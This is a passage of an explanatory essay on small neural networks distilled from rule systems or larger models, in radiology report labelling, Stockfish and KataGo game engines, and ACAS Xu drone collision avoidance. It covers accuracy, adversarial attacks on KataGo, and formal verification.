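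The method also extends to longer lists of findings. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) used a similar method to train a BERT-based labeler for 76 categories.

### New hospitals, children and other languages

CheX-GPT's test reports came from the same hospital as its training reports, so its scores don't show how well it would do elsewhere. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ChestPheNoT*, tested different student models across hospitals. They trained models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 22,000 Boston reports. CheXbert, which had itself learned from the CheXpert rules, supplied the labels, and an open model with 72 billion parameters picked out supporting passages.

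The table gives F1 for present findings on three sets of reports that people labeled. The second set comes from the same hospital as the first but uses different categories. The third uses the second set's categories on reports from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

| Labeler | Boston | Boston, new categories | NIH, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert rules | 83.6 | 70.9 | 78.6 |
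| CheXbert | 88.1 | 80.1 | 82.6 |
| Student, 0.5 billion parameters | 82.7 | 79.9 | 78.1 |
| Student, 3 billion parameters | 84.2 | 81.3 | 84.6 |

The rules lost 5.0 points between the first set and the NIH reports, and CheXbert lost 5.5. CheXbert was more accurate on both sets, but its accuracy was no more stable. The smallest student scored slightly below the rules on two of the three sets and far above them on the other. The largest student beat its teacher by 2.0 points on the NIH reports, a gap that chance would not easily explain. Without a final round of reinforcement learning, however, the two were level, and Yu and colleagues trained each model only once. Every student scored below CheXbert on the original Boston set, and they note that CheXbert's errors also limit what a student can learn.

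Uncertain findings caused the most trouble. Yu and colleagues also scored how well each labeler told present, absent and uncertain findings apart. The rules fell from 78.2 on the first Boston set to 49.5 on the NIH set, CheXbert from 94.8 to 56.9, and the largest student from 89.8 to 58.7. Uncertain findings made up 13% of the Boston set and 26% of the NIH set. The people who labeled the NIH set also counted some findings described as "stable" or "unchanged" as uncertain, so part of the drop reflects a change in labeling convention.

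Children's reports have their own vocabulary. In *Can Modern NLP Systems Reliably Annotate Chest Radiography Exams?*, Hegde, Ninan and colleagues (2025) ran six systems on 95,008 reports from a children's hospital. The CheXpert rules and CheXbert both scored 56% against a majority vote of the six systems, so the figure measures agreement with other software. More tellingly, the two scored within three points of each other in 11 of 13 categories. Both also marked "No appreciable pneumothorax on the left" as uncertain, although the phrase means none is visible. These similarities are what one would expect if CheXbert still reproduces much of the behaviour of the CheXpert rules, whose labels it was first trained on.

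Rare findings cause different problems for the two kinds of labeler. *CLEAR* (2025) attributes the BERT-based labeler's trouble with fractures to a shortage of examples. The rules did poorly on unusual pleural findings because the wording fell outside their patterns. The paper also found that a prompted language model did better than both labelers.

A change of language is harder still. *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023) describes a new labeler based on the CheXpert design, for which a radiologist annotated 1,086 reports. A multilingual network can at least process reports in a new language, though training it on English may not help. In *MOSAIC*, Schiavone, Fraccaro and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on English reports from Boston, and its F1 on Danish reports fell from 62 to 58. Adding Danish reports to a training set that also included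 Spanish and French ones raised the Danish score to 82.

However, the model's score on Boston reports fell from 87 to 76 as the team added other datasets, while a 12-billion-parameter model held steady. The drop looks like the forgetting that can follow retraining, but the Boston test had only 100 reports, and the added datasets also used different labels. Schiavone and colleagues used labels that radiologists had made or checked, so their results are weak evidence about errors inherited from a frontier model. The language problem would probably affect a distilled student too if all its training reports were in English. Correcting it may not take many labelled reports. With some data augmentation, 80 labelled Danish reports brought the model to a weighted F1 of 82, compared with 86 for the full set of 1,600.

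### What the rules still offer

Errors are easier to trace in a rule system. When *Radiology Text Analysis System (RadText)* (2022) processes the sentence "There is no pneumonia or pneumothorax," its output marks pneumothorax as absent and includes the ID of the rule responsible, nn180, so a maintainer can go straight to that rule. Yu and colleagues' student models make their answers partly traceable by quoting the report with each one. On the NIH reports, over 99% of the final quotations appeared in the text. GPT-4.1, as judge, accepted 89% of the quotations for present findings and 96% for absent ones, but only 42% for uncertain ones. A quotation helps a reviewer check an answer, but it doesn't show what to change in the network.

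Privacy is no longer much of a reason to prefer rules. A hospital can run CheXbert or a 3-billion-parameter student on its own computers, so patients' reports never leave the building. *PromptRad* (2026) makes this case for a small BERT-based labeler that performs about as well as GPT-4 when trained on a few labeled reports. Privacy is still a problem when the student is trained on a closed model's outputs, because the closed model has to read the training reports. Yu and colleagues avoided this by running their 72-billion-parameter model locally.

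The rule-based CheXpert labeler is also slower than CheXbert. On one processor core, it took 36 hours to label 190,460 Impressions, while CheXbert took 3.7 hours. With a graphics card, CheXbert took about 18 minutes. The student models in *ChestPheNoT* are larger than CheXbert and generate five answers per report, but their weights take up only about 1 to 6 gigabytes.

Rules have a clearer advantage when reports follow a template. In *Who labels best?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) studied 2,923 CT reports on blood clots in the lungs, which radiologists had completed on a 14-field form. Their rules accepted a value only if it exactly matched a permitted one and passed consistency checks. Otherwise the rules flagged the field, which happened in 1.9% of cases. The team found no errors in a random audit of 400 accepted values.

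The rules alone had an F1 of 81 because they abstained on every field that someone had edited or filled with free text. The best language models scored 98, and one of them, Falcon3-10b, ran locally. Using the rules first and sending only the flagged fields to a language model gave 99 and cut the number of model calls by 86%. The reference answers treated every value the rules accepted as correct, which favors the rules and the combination, though the audit suggests that this made little difference. These language models were prompted, not distilled for the task, but a small distilled model could process the flagged fields in the same way. The CheXpert rules could not flag such cases for a model, because they label a mention that matches no rule as a present finding.

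## Chess and Go: hand-written evaluation replaced by small networks

Reliable labels are easier to get in chess than in radiology, where labels are scarce and radiologists disagree about doubtful findings. A computer can score as many chess positions as time allows, and every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Chess also offers a well-documented case of a small network replacing a mature rule system. Stockfish, a free chess program maintained by volunteers, plays better than any human and judged positions with hand-written rules until 2020. Its developers then trained a network to do that job and measured the difference over 100,000 games.

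### How a chess engine uses an evaluation

A chess engine looks ahead by trying moves, replies to those moves, replies to the replies and so on, a process called *search*. It can rarely follow the game to its end, so it stops after some number of moves and uses an *evaluation function* to score each position it has reached.

Suppose White is choosing between moves A and B. Scores are in pawns, and positive scores favor White. Black has two replies to A, leading to positions worth +0.3 and −0.2. Black would pick the second, so A is worth −0.2. The first reply to B that the engine tries leads to −1.0. Black can do at least that well after B, so B must be worse than A, and the engine skips Black's other replies. This shortcut, *alpha-beta pruning*, lets the engine look much further ahead in the same time, so its choice of move depends on how it evaluates positions many moves away.

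Cafiero (2026), in *Chess*, reproduces the code that combined Stockfish's hand-written rules for the middle of the game. The code adds up about ten terms. The largest is usually material, for which beginners learn to count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and the queen as 9. Other terms reward pieces on good squares, a sound pawn structure, freedom of movement, threats, control of space, a safe king, and *passed pawns*, which no enemy pawn can stop from advancing. For most terms, the code subtracts one side's score from the other's. It then adjusts the total for how winnable the position is.

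Much depends on the weight of each term, which Stockfish's developers tuned on Fishtest, where volunteers' computers play one version of the program against another. Even so, such rules have exceptions. Cafiero quotes Claude Shannon, who explained in 1950 how to program a computer for chess: "Probably any chess principle can be contradicted by particular counterexamples."

### A network built for speed

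The replacement is an *efficiently updatable neural network*, or NNUE (the initials reversed), a design that came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A slower evaluation leaves less time for search. According to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, Stockfish evaluated about 100 million positions per second with its rules and 50 million with the first network.

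That network took two lists of 41,024 inputs, one for each king. Each input stands for a combination such as "my king is on e1 and my knight is on g1", and is 1 if that combination is on the board and 0 otherwise. Each of the king's 64 possible squares has 641 inputs. Of these, 640 cover the ten other types of piece (five per side) on each of the 64 squares, and one is unused, left over from shogi. A chess position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so nearly all the inputs are 0.

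The first layer of the network turns each list into 256 numbers. Every input has its own column of 256 weights, and the layer adds up the columns of the inputs that equal 1, plus a constant. When White's knight goes from g1 to f3, only two inputs on White's list change, so the engine can correct the old total:

new total = old total − w(king e1, knight g1) + w(king e1, knight f3)

where each w is one column of weights. A capture requires a third column, for the piece that leaves the board. Adding up the total from scratch would take as many as 30 columns, and the engine does this only when a king moves, since that changes every combination on that king's list. The remaining layers have to run in full each time, but they are tiny. They hold about 17,500 weights, compared with 10.5 million in the first layer.

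The first teacher was the old rule system with search added. Suppose material is equal but Black will inevitably lose a rook in four moves. The rules alone might score this position near zero. With search, they score it at about five pawns in White's favor, and the student network trains on the second score. It therefore learns to recognize patterns that precede the loss of a rook, so it could evaluate positions better than the rules alone, even though it was trained on their output. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the training set contained millions of positions scored this way.

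Later Stockfish networks had a stronger teacher in Leela Chess Zero, an open project whose much larger network learned from millions of games against itself. Leela evaluates only about 40,000 positions per second but judges each one better. In June 2021 the project announced in *The importance of open data* that Stockfish's newest network had been trained on Leela's data. The notes for Stockfish 14 describe training data that combined billions of positions scored by Leela with billions scored by Stockfish. By 2026, for Stockfish 19, the developers were using hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network. Training a small network to imitate a large one is distillation in the usual sense, though this teacher handles only chess and can score any position on request.

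### What the network was worth

In the main test of August 2020, Stockfish with the network won 24,193 games against the version with hand-written rules, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. Each player had ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move. The network version scored 63%, which is a lead of 93 points on the Elo scale of chess strength, with a margin of error of about 2. In 40,000 longer games on more processor threads, the lead was 89 points. Stockfish had been gaining about 80 points a year, so this one change brought more than a typical year's progress, even though it halved the number of positions searched per second.

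The comparison was not tilted toward the student network, which was new, while the rules had been tuned for years. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, gives a larger figure for the first release with the network, but that release also contained other improvements. The Stockfish documentation page *Syzygy tablebases* puts the rules about 250 points behind. By then the developers had stopped working on the rules while the networks kept improving, so the 2020 tests are a better guide to the difference between the two methods.

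The hand-written rules stayed in use at first. On the day the network arrived, a developer restricted it to positions where the two sides had fairly equal material (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, 2020). The faster rules handled the lopsided positions, where a rough answer is usually enough. The radiology system that used rules for clean template fields and a language model for the rest divided its work similarly.

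The chess program Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation alongside a neural network for three years. In *Remove classical evaluation*, the developers explained that the old code made up roughly a quarter of the program, had not produced the new ideas they hoped for, and was now worth only about 2 Elo points. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lost between 1.7 and 2.4 points. They accepted this loss to avoid maintaining the code, although they thought the rules were probably the best of their kind. The documentation dates the removal to August 2023, but Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) shows a developer already cleaning up after it on July 13.

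Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the hand-written evaluation, used a second, smaller network for easily decided positions. Stockfish 19 removed that network too, because it had misjudged some of those positions. Even a narrow task that looks easy can contain edge cases that a small distilled network gets wrong.

### Why chess suits a student, and where engines still fail

Stockfish's developers have an easier time than most people who distill a model. If a network does badly in some kind of position, they can generate millions more of that kind and have Leela score them. Training a new network then takes a couple of hours, according to the notes for Stockfish 14. Fishtest shows whether the new network wins more games, which doesn't depend on whether the teacher was right. The radiology researchers, by contrast, had to pay experts for every label that did not come from a teacher.

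Search also compensates for many of the student's mistakes. The 2020 network's input did not include whether a king could still castle or whether a pawn could be captured *en passant*. That did little harm, because hand-written code generates the legal moves, and search plays out the consequences before the network scores the result. If the network overrates a position in which a queen is about to be captured, search usually finds the capture. Stockfish is therefore still largely a rule system, with a student in one part of it. Some of the rules also prevent silent errors. A network will return a score for any input, whereas Stockfish 19 checks the position first and, if the check fails, prints the reason and shuts down.

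Search helps much less when an evaluation mistake persists at every depth it reaches. The usual example is a *fortress*, a position in which the weaker side cannot make progress but the stronger side cannot break through. Suppose White has a king, a pawn on h6 and a light-squared bishop, while Black has only a king on h8. White is four points ahead on the beginner's count. The pawn has to reach h8 to become a queen, but h8 is a dark square, so the bishop can never drive Black's king away from it and the game is a draw. An engine that counts material will score White four points ahead whether it searches five, ten or twenty moves deep.

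This fortress is easy to describe, so a programmer can write a rule for it. Stockfish can also look it up in *tablebases*, files that store the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces. The full set takes up about 17 terabytes. Fortresses with more pieces take too many forms to list, and no tablebase covers them. According to the release notes for Stockfish 18 (2026), the program now evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions" because of changes to the search, including one that corrects the network's scores using patterns found while searching. The notes include no figures.

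### Attacks on KataGo

The opponents in these chess tests were meant to play well, whereas researchers working on Go trained opponents solely to find a strong program's mistakes. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, also combines a network with search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and search explores the most promising suggestions. The network then trains to match the moves that search settled on and to predict who won. Because it learns from search guided by an earlier version of itself, rather than from a person or an outside model, evidence from KataGo applies only partly to small models distilled from frontier language models.

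In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking network against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the attacker's side of the games as training data. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone who downloads the program can, but could not read its weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker began to win.

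The first successful attack exploited passing. A Go game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on, a player cannot count an area that still contains enemy stones. The attacker secured one corner and left a few stones inside KataGo's areas. When KataGo played without search, it passed too early, and the attacker then passed to end the game, winning 99.9% of games this way. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

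Wang and colleagues stopped this attack with the study's only hand-written defense, a rule that forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. The rule made KataGo slightly weaker overall. KataGo with the rule won about 46% of its games against KataGo without it. The rule also created a weakness in *seki*, a standoff in which whoever plays first loses stones, so the right move can be to pass. In one such position, ordinary KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while KataGo with the rule had to play and lost by 25.5. Another attacker that Wang and colleagues trained learned to set up these standoffs repeatedly, though it lost to KataGo without the rule.

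Against KataGo with the passing rule, training produced a much more serious attack. The attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group, so that KataGo's own stones form a large ring. It then fills the empty points around the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, so withholding decisions below a confidence threshold would have given its owner no warning.

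More search helped KataGo, but less than one might expect. It already plays better than any human when it examines a few hundred positions per move. When it examined 4,096, the attacker beat it in 97% of games. At ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the attack from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Others have since used ring attacks against several other leading Go programs.

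### Attempts at defense

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began using positions with a ring attack under way to start a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved program, it learned a variant that worked.

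Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defenses. The first was the KataGo developers' own defense, after another year of training. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third was a new program that used a *vision transformer* instead of the usual *convolutional* network. They chose it because KataGo's developer suspected that convolutional networks failed on large rings because they judged groups by looking at small neighborhoods.

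| Program under attack | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defense | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defense | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
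| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on those two attacks | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
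| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

All three failed against an attacker that could keep training, though the second helped somewhat. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier attacker in the series, and the separately trained attacker had little success once KataGo searched 4,096 positions. But that attacker had used less than 5% of the computing power spent on KataGo. Human players found the new rings similar to the old ones and no harder to defend against. The network apparently learned the particular rings it had trained on without learning what they had in common.

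The gift attack, which did not involve rings, led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit and then left it unable to recapture, because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position. KataGo's network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, but that did not ensure that the network used the information.

The transformer also lost, so the convolutional design is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, in which a program plays only against copies of itself. If both copies evaluate a ring as safe, neither tries to capture it, so no game result corrects the error. The model trained on labels from the CheXpert rules had a similar problem with phrases that the rules always got wrong. Training against more varied opponents might help. The team also recommends developing faster ways to find attacks, since creating attackers took 18 times as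 much computing power as training KataGo to resist them.

### Average strength and the worst case

A program's rating is an average over the opponents it plays. A flaw that loses one ordinary game in 10,000 would lower its score by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice when the margin of error in Stockfish's 60,000-game test was nearly 0.3. But an opponent who knows how to bring about the losing position can do so in most games, however strong the program is on average. KataGo had been public for about three years, with many professionals among its users, before anyone is known to have exploited the ring.

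Elo ratings also assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, so no set of ratings could describe all three results. The same caution applies to Stockfish's 93 points, which measure ordinary play. Wang and colleagues tested only Go and note that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

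None of this shows that hand-written rules would have held up better. In both papers, the main results are for attacks on programs that use neural networks. The first paper uses GNU Go, an older hand-written program, to estimate another program's strength. A hand-written program might well avoid the mistake with rings, because code that counts the empty points next to a group gets the right answer whatever the group's shape. KataGo itself contains an exact test of this kind, which identifies groups that the enemy could not capture even with unlimited moves in a row. Most groups in the middle of a game do not pass this test, and judging them is the hard part of Go. GNU Go judges them so much worse than KataGo that an attacker could beat it with ordinary good play.

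## Aircraft collision avoidance: a decision table copied into small networks

Researchers found KataGo's weaknesses by training attackers, but when one attacker fails, a better one may still succeed. *Formal verification* can settle such questions for some small networks by proving mathematically that a network meets a stated property for every input in a given range. Much of the research on it has used the same example, a set of 45 networks that tell a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. These networks were trained to copy a table of decisions, so researchers can also check them against it entry by entry.

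### From hand-written logic to a computed table

Large airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its logic by hand. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and its partners spent decades refining it, according to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012). The logic has to handle noisy sensors and pilots who react differently. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the risk for jet airliners at one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours, though much of the credit also belongs to better air traffic surveillance. But *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) notes that the logic is difficult to modify and doesn't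 easily accept new kinds of sensor data. DEC's XCON was also difficult to modify.

For the successor, ACAS X, engineers do not write the decisions themselves. They write a model of encounters, which gives the probability of each possible next situation, and they assign costs to events such as a collision or a needless alert. A computer then calculates the expected cost of each advisory in each situation:

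Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the situation, a is the advisory, c is the immediate cost, and P is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The sum covers all possible next situations, and "min" selects the lowest-cost advisory a′ in each. The results fill a table. The table is not a rule system in the usual sense, because nobody wrote its entries and they come without reasons. But it is explicit, and anyone can look up what it will do.

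The drone version, ACAS Xu, also advises turns, which requires a much larger table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced it by a factor of 180, to 120 million situations with five scores each, which took up just over 2 gigabytes. That was still too large for existing aircraft computers, which needed a version of about 120 megabytes, and certifying new computers is slow and expensive.

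### How the table and a network choose

In one simulated encounter, a slow drone has a much faster aircraft, called the intruder, almost directly behind it. The system receives seven inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 54,540 feet, about 10 miles |
| Direction of the intruder | 165.5° to the left of the drone's nose |
| Intruder's heading | 17° to the right of the drone's |
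| Drone's speed | 114 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | 1,100 feet per second |
| Time until the two are at the same altitude | 0 seconds (they already are) |
| Previous advisory | Clear of conflict |

The five possible advisories are clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5° per second), and a strong left or right turn (3° per second). The table-based system rounds the inputs to the nearest situation in the table, reads the cost of each advisory there, and gives the one with the lowest cost.

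The student system has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine time steps, and it uses the last two inputs to select one. The other five inputs go through six layers of 50 units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A final layer produces five estimated costs, and the system again picks the lowest. In this encounter it advises a weak right turn. One second later it decides again, using a different network because the previous advisory is now "weak right".

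### What the copying changed

Julian and colleagues first trained a single 2.4-megabyte network. Training it to match the table's costs was not enough, because a small error can change which advisory has the lowest cost. Suppose the table gives "weak right" a cost of 10.0 and "clear of conflict" 10.2. A network that misses each by 0.15 can reverse their order. With an ordinary squared-error loss, the network reproduced 72 to 74% of the table's turn advisories. When the researchers penalized errors more heavily for making the best advisory look worse or the others look better, it reproduced 90 to 94%. The network's advisory differed from the table's in 2% of all situations, or about 2.4 million table entries.

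The single network was 50 times slower than the table, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small ones. In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of small networks had about 25% more near collisions than the table, partly because of a penalty that the table applies in a narrow band of situations to stop alerts from ending too early. The networks smoothed over the sudden jump that this penalty creates, so the team removed the penalty from the training data and used a formula to add it to the networks' output.

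The networks were also harder to repair than the table. Designers tune ACAS Xu by adjusting the costs after the system reads them from the table. These adjustments changed the table's decisions as intended but had less effect on the networks' decisions, because the special loss had widened the gap between the best advisory and the rest. The team had to retrain the networks with the adjustments included. The retrained networks had 1.45 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.47 for the table, a difference of about 20 in 1,470 that could well be chance. They reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

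A network can also improve on the table it was trained to copy. The table's costs jump from one grid point to the next, while a network's vary smoothly. In one simulated encounter, the networks gave a warning seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near collision.

A later comparison, in Boniol, Brunel and colleagues' *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), is less favorable to the networks. It tested five of the 45 networks used in most verification research. They agreed with the table in 92 to 99% of situations where the correct advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of those where it was a turn. Julian and colleagues scored different networks at 90 to 94%, and apparently used a different table too, since Boniol and colleagues' five tables have about 90 million situations each. Part of the gap between the two results may therefore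 come from comparing networks with tables they were not trained on. Both teams still found more errors among the turns, which are much rarer than "clear of conflict" and matter more.

### Proofs about single decisions

A computer can in principle check a property of the table by going through every entry. A network accepts any combination of numbers, including those between the grid points, so testing cannot cover every input. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that can check a property over a whole range of inputs. It searches the range for a *counterexample*, an input that breaks the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds throughout that range.

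Each of a network's 300 units is either on, passing its total along, or off, giving zero. For any one combination of on and off units, the solver only has to solve a set of linear equations and inequalities, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Reluplex starts with the linear part and lets units temporarily break the on-off rule, then corrects them one by one. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when a unit needs repeated correction. The method can finish because most units never need this split.

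Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: cost of "clear of conflict" stays under a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 |
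| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 |
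| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

Each property also sets exact limits. Property 3, for example, covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the drone and 960 for the intruder.

Katz and colleagues considered the failures of property 2 acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The failure of property 8 was a real copying error, in which the network gave a different advisory from the table. They planned to retrain that network. Retraining changes the weights, so the solver has to repeat every proof about that network, but proofs about the other 44 still stand. Katz and colleagues acknowledge a small chance of error in the proofs, because the solver used rounded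 computer arithmetic.

### Searching backward from a collision

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision, so a system could satisfy all of them and still steer a drone into another aircraft through a series of individually reasonable turns. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined whole encounters instead.

Bak and Tran worked backward from near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft at the same altitude come within 500 feet of each other. They divided these situations into about 1.27 million groups, covering every permitted speed and heading. For each group, a program calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each of the five advisories. It then ran the networks on those earlier positions and kept only the ones where the networks would have given that advisory. It repeated this second by second.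 If no earlier positions remained, nothing could lead to that group of collisions. If it reached a position where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it had found a complete path from a safe start to a collision.

The program rounded the networks' inputs to a grid to keep the number of cases finite. A collision path found this way might depend on the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one with the original networks and used a finer grid if the collision disappeared. They assumed easier conditions than a real system faces, with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, constant speeds and an intruder flying in a straight line.

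The program usually found a real collision in less than a minute. One was the encounter described above, in which the intruder was going to cross well behind the drone and pass on its right. Based on the positions and speeds that Bak and Tran list, the aircraft would have come no closer than about 4,250 feet on their existing courses. The networks instead advised right turns for the next 54 seconds, which turned the drone almost 90° into the intruder's path and brought the two within 254 feet of each other.

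That intruder was flying at close to the speed of sound, but in another collision the intruder was flying at 390 feet per second, about 270 miles per hour. Shortly before that collision, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" just as the intruder's direction went from −180° to 180°. Both numbers mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump was probably the cause.

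Random simulations would have had trouble finding such cases. An average of 17 out of every 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude ended in a near collision. Across 150 million encounters, no near collision involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second. A directed search, like the Go attackers, found failures that hardly affect average results.

The same method can prove safety under narrower conditions. With the drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, no path led to a collision, and the proof took 32 minutes. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the system was unsafe again. The proof applies only to networks with rounded inputs, so an aircraft would have to round its inputs in the same way.

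These results concern an early research prototype. Bak and Tran did not test the slightly smaller networks that Julian and colleagues retrained. They also did not run the search on the table, so the table itself may cause some of the collisions.

### Errors in the table itself

Boniol and colleagues checked the table against the ten properties and report that it violates properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 after at least some previous advisories. These results are only loosely comparable with those for the networks. Properties 1 and 2 concern costs, which their version of the table leaves out, so they cannot have run the same test. The violations of 5 and 7 follow previous advisories that Katz and colleagues did not examine for those properties. The table does satisfy property 8, which confirms that the network's failure on that property came from copying the table.

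Even so, a perfect copy of the table would not satisfy every property that experts wrote down. It could also be unsafe in ways that no property covers, because the table depends on a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, and that model may be inaccurate. If intruders turn more sharply than they do in the model, the table and an exact copy of it will be wrong in the same way.

### Keeping the guarantee

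One fix is to keep the part of the table that the network gets wrong. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) ran small networks on every situation in two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X and stored the correct advisory wherever a network erred. In flight, the system would check this list of exceptions first and use the network only if the situation wasn't on it. The method resembles ripple-down rules, with a network in place of the first rule. The combined system matches the table at every grid point however bad the network is, because a worse network only makes the list longer.

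For turns, the networks were right in 99.65% of situations, and the whole system took up 4.8 megabytes. For climbs and descents, they were right in 97.8%, and the system took up 223 megabytes, over 99% of which was the list of exceptions. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would cut the total to about 20 megabytes. The simplified turning system assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and a full version would be considerably larger.

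The guarantee doesn't cover the network's behavior between grid points, so the system has to round its inputs. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier design, from 2021, that avoided rounding by bounding the network's errors. It divided the situations into 304,000 boxes, and verification tools computed which advisories the network could give anywhere inside each box. If any of them disagreed with the table, the system used the table for that box. The proof covered only aircraft at the same altitude and one fixed pair of speeds.

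Self-correcting networks add a step that changes the output whenever it would break a stated property. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) reports that this guarantees the relevant properties for all 45 networks. The step can't prevent an error that no stated property rules out, such as turning a drone into the path of an aircraft that would have missed it.

Boniol and colleagues stored each table as a *binary decision diagram*, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the digits of the inputs, instead of using a network. Wherever two branches continue identically, the diagram stores the continuation once. Since neighboring situations usually call for the same advisory, this shrank each table from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 without changing any advisories. Together, the five tables take up about 12 megabytes, a tenth of the space Julian and colleagues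 were aiming for. On small aircraft-type computers, the diagrams also ran 25 to 70 times faster than the networks on average.

For a single intruder, explicit code now does the job the networks were meant for, without approximation. A program can easily check the code, but at 1.5 million machine-generated lines it is too long for a person to read. It also stores only the best advisory. When several intruders are nearby, ACAS Xu compares the costs of each advisory across all of them. The 45 networks still estimate those costs, but the diagrams leave them out.

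### Certification and verification in 2026

Aviation authorities have so far issued only initial guidance on certifying systems that use machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a concept paper in 2024. When Christensen and colleagues wrote in August 2026, a proposed revision was out for consultation and an industry standard, AS6983, was forthcoming. Christensen and colleagues report that some machine-learning systems, including one that recognizes runway signs, have proved compatible with existing approval processes up to level C. The usual methods are not enough for levels B and A, which cover more dangerous failures. Christensen and colleagues argue that their list of exceptions meets several of the agency's objectives because it replaces an estimate of the network's error rate with a complete check.

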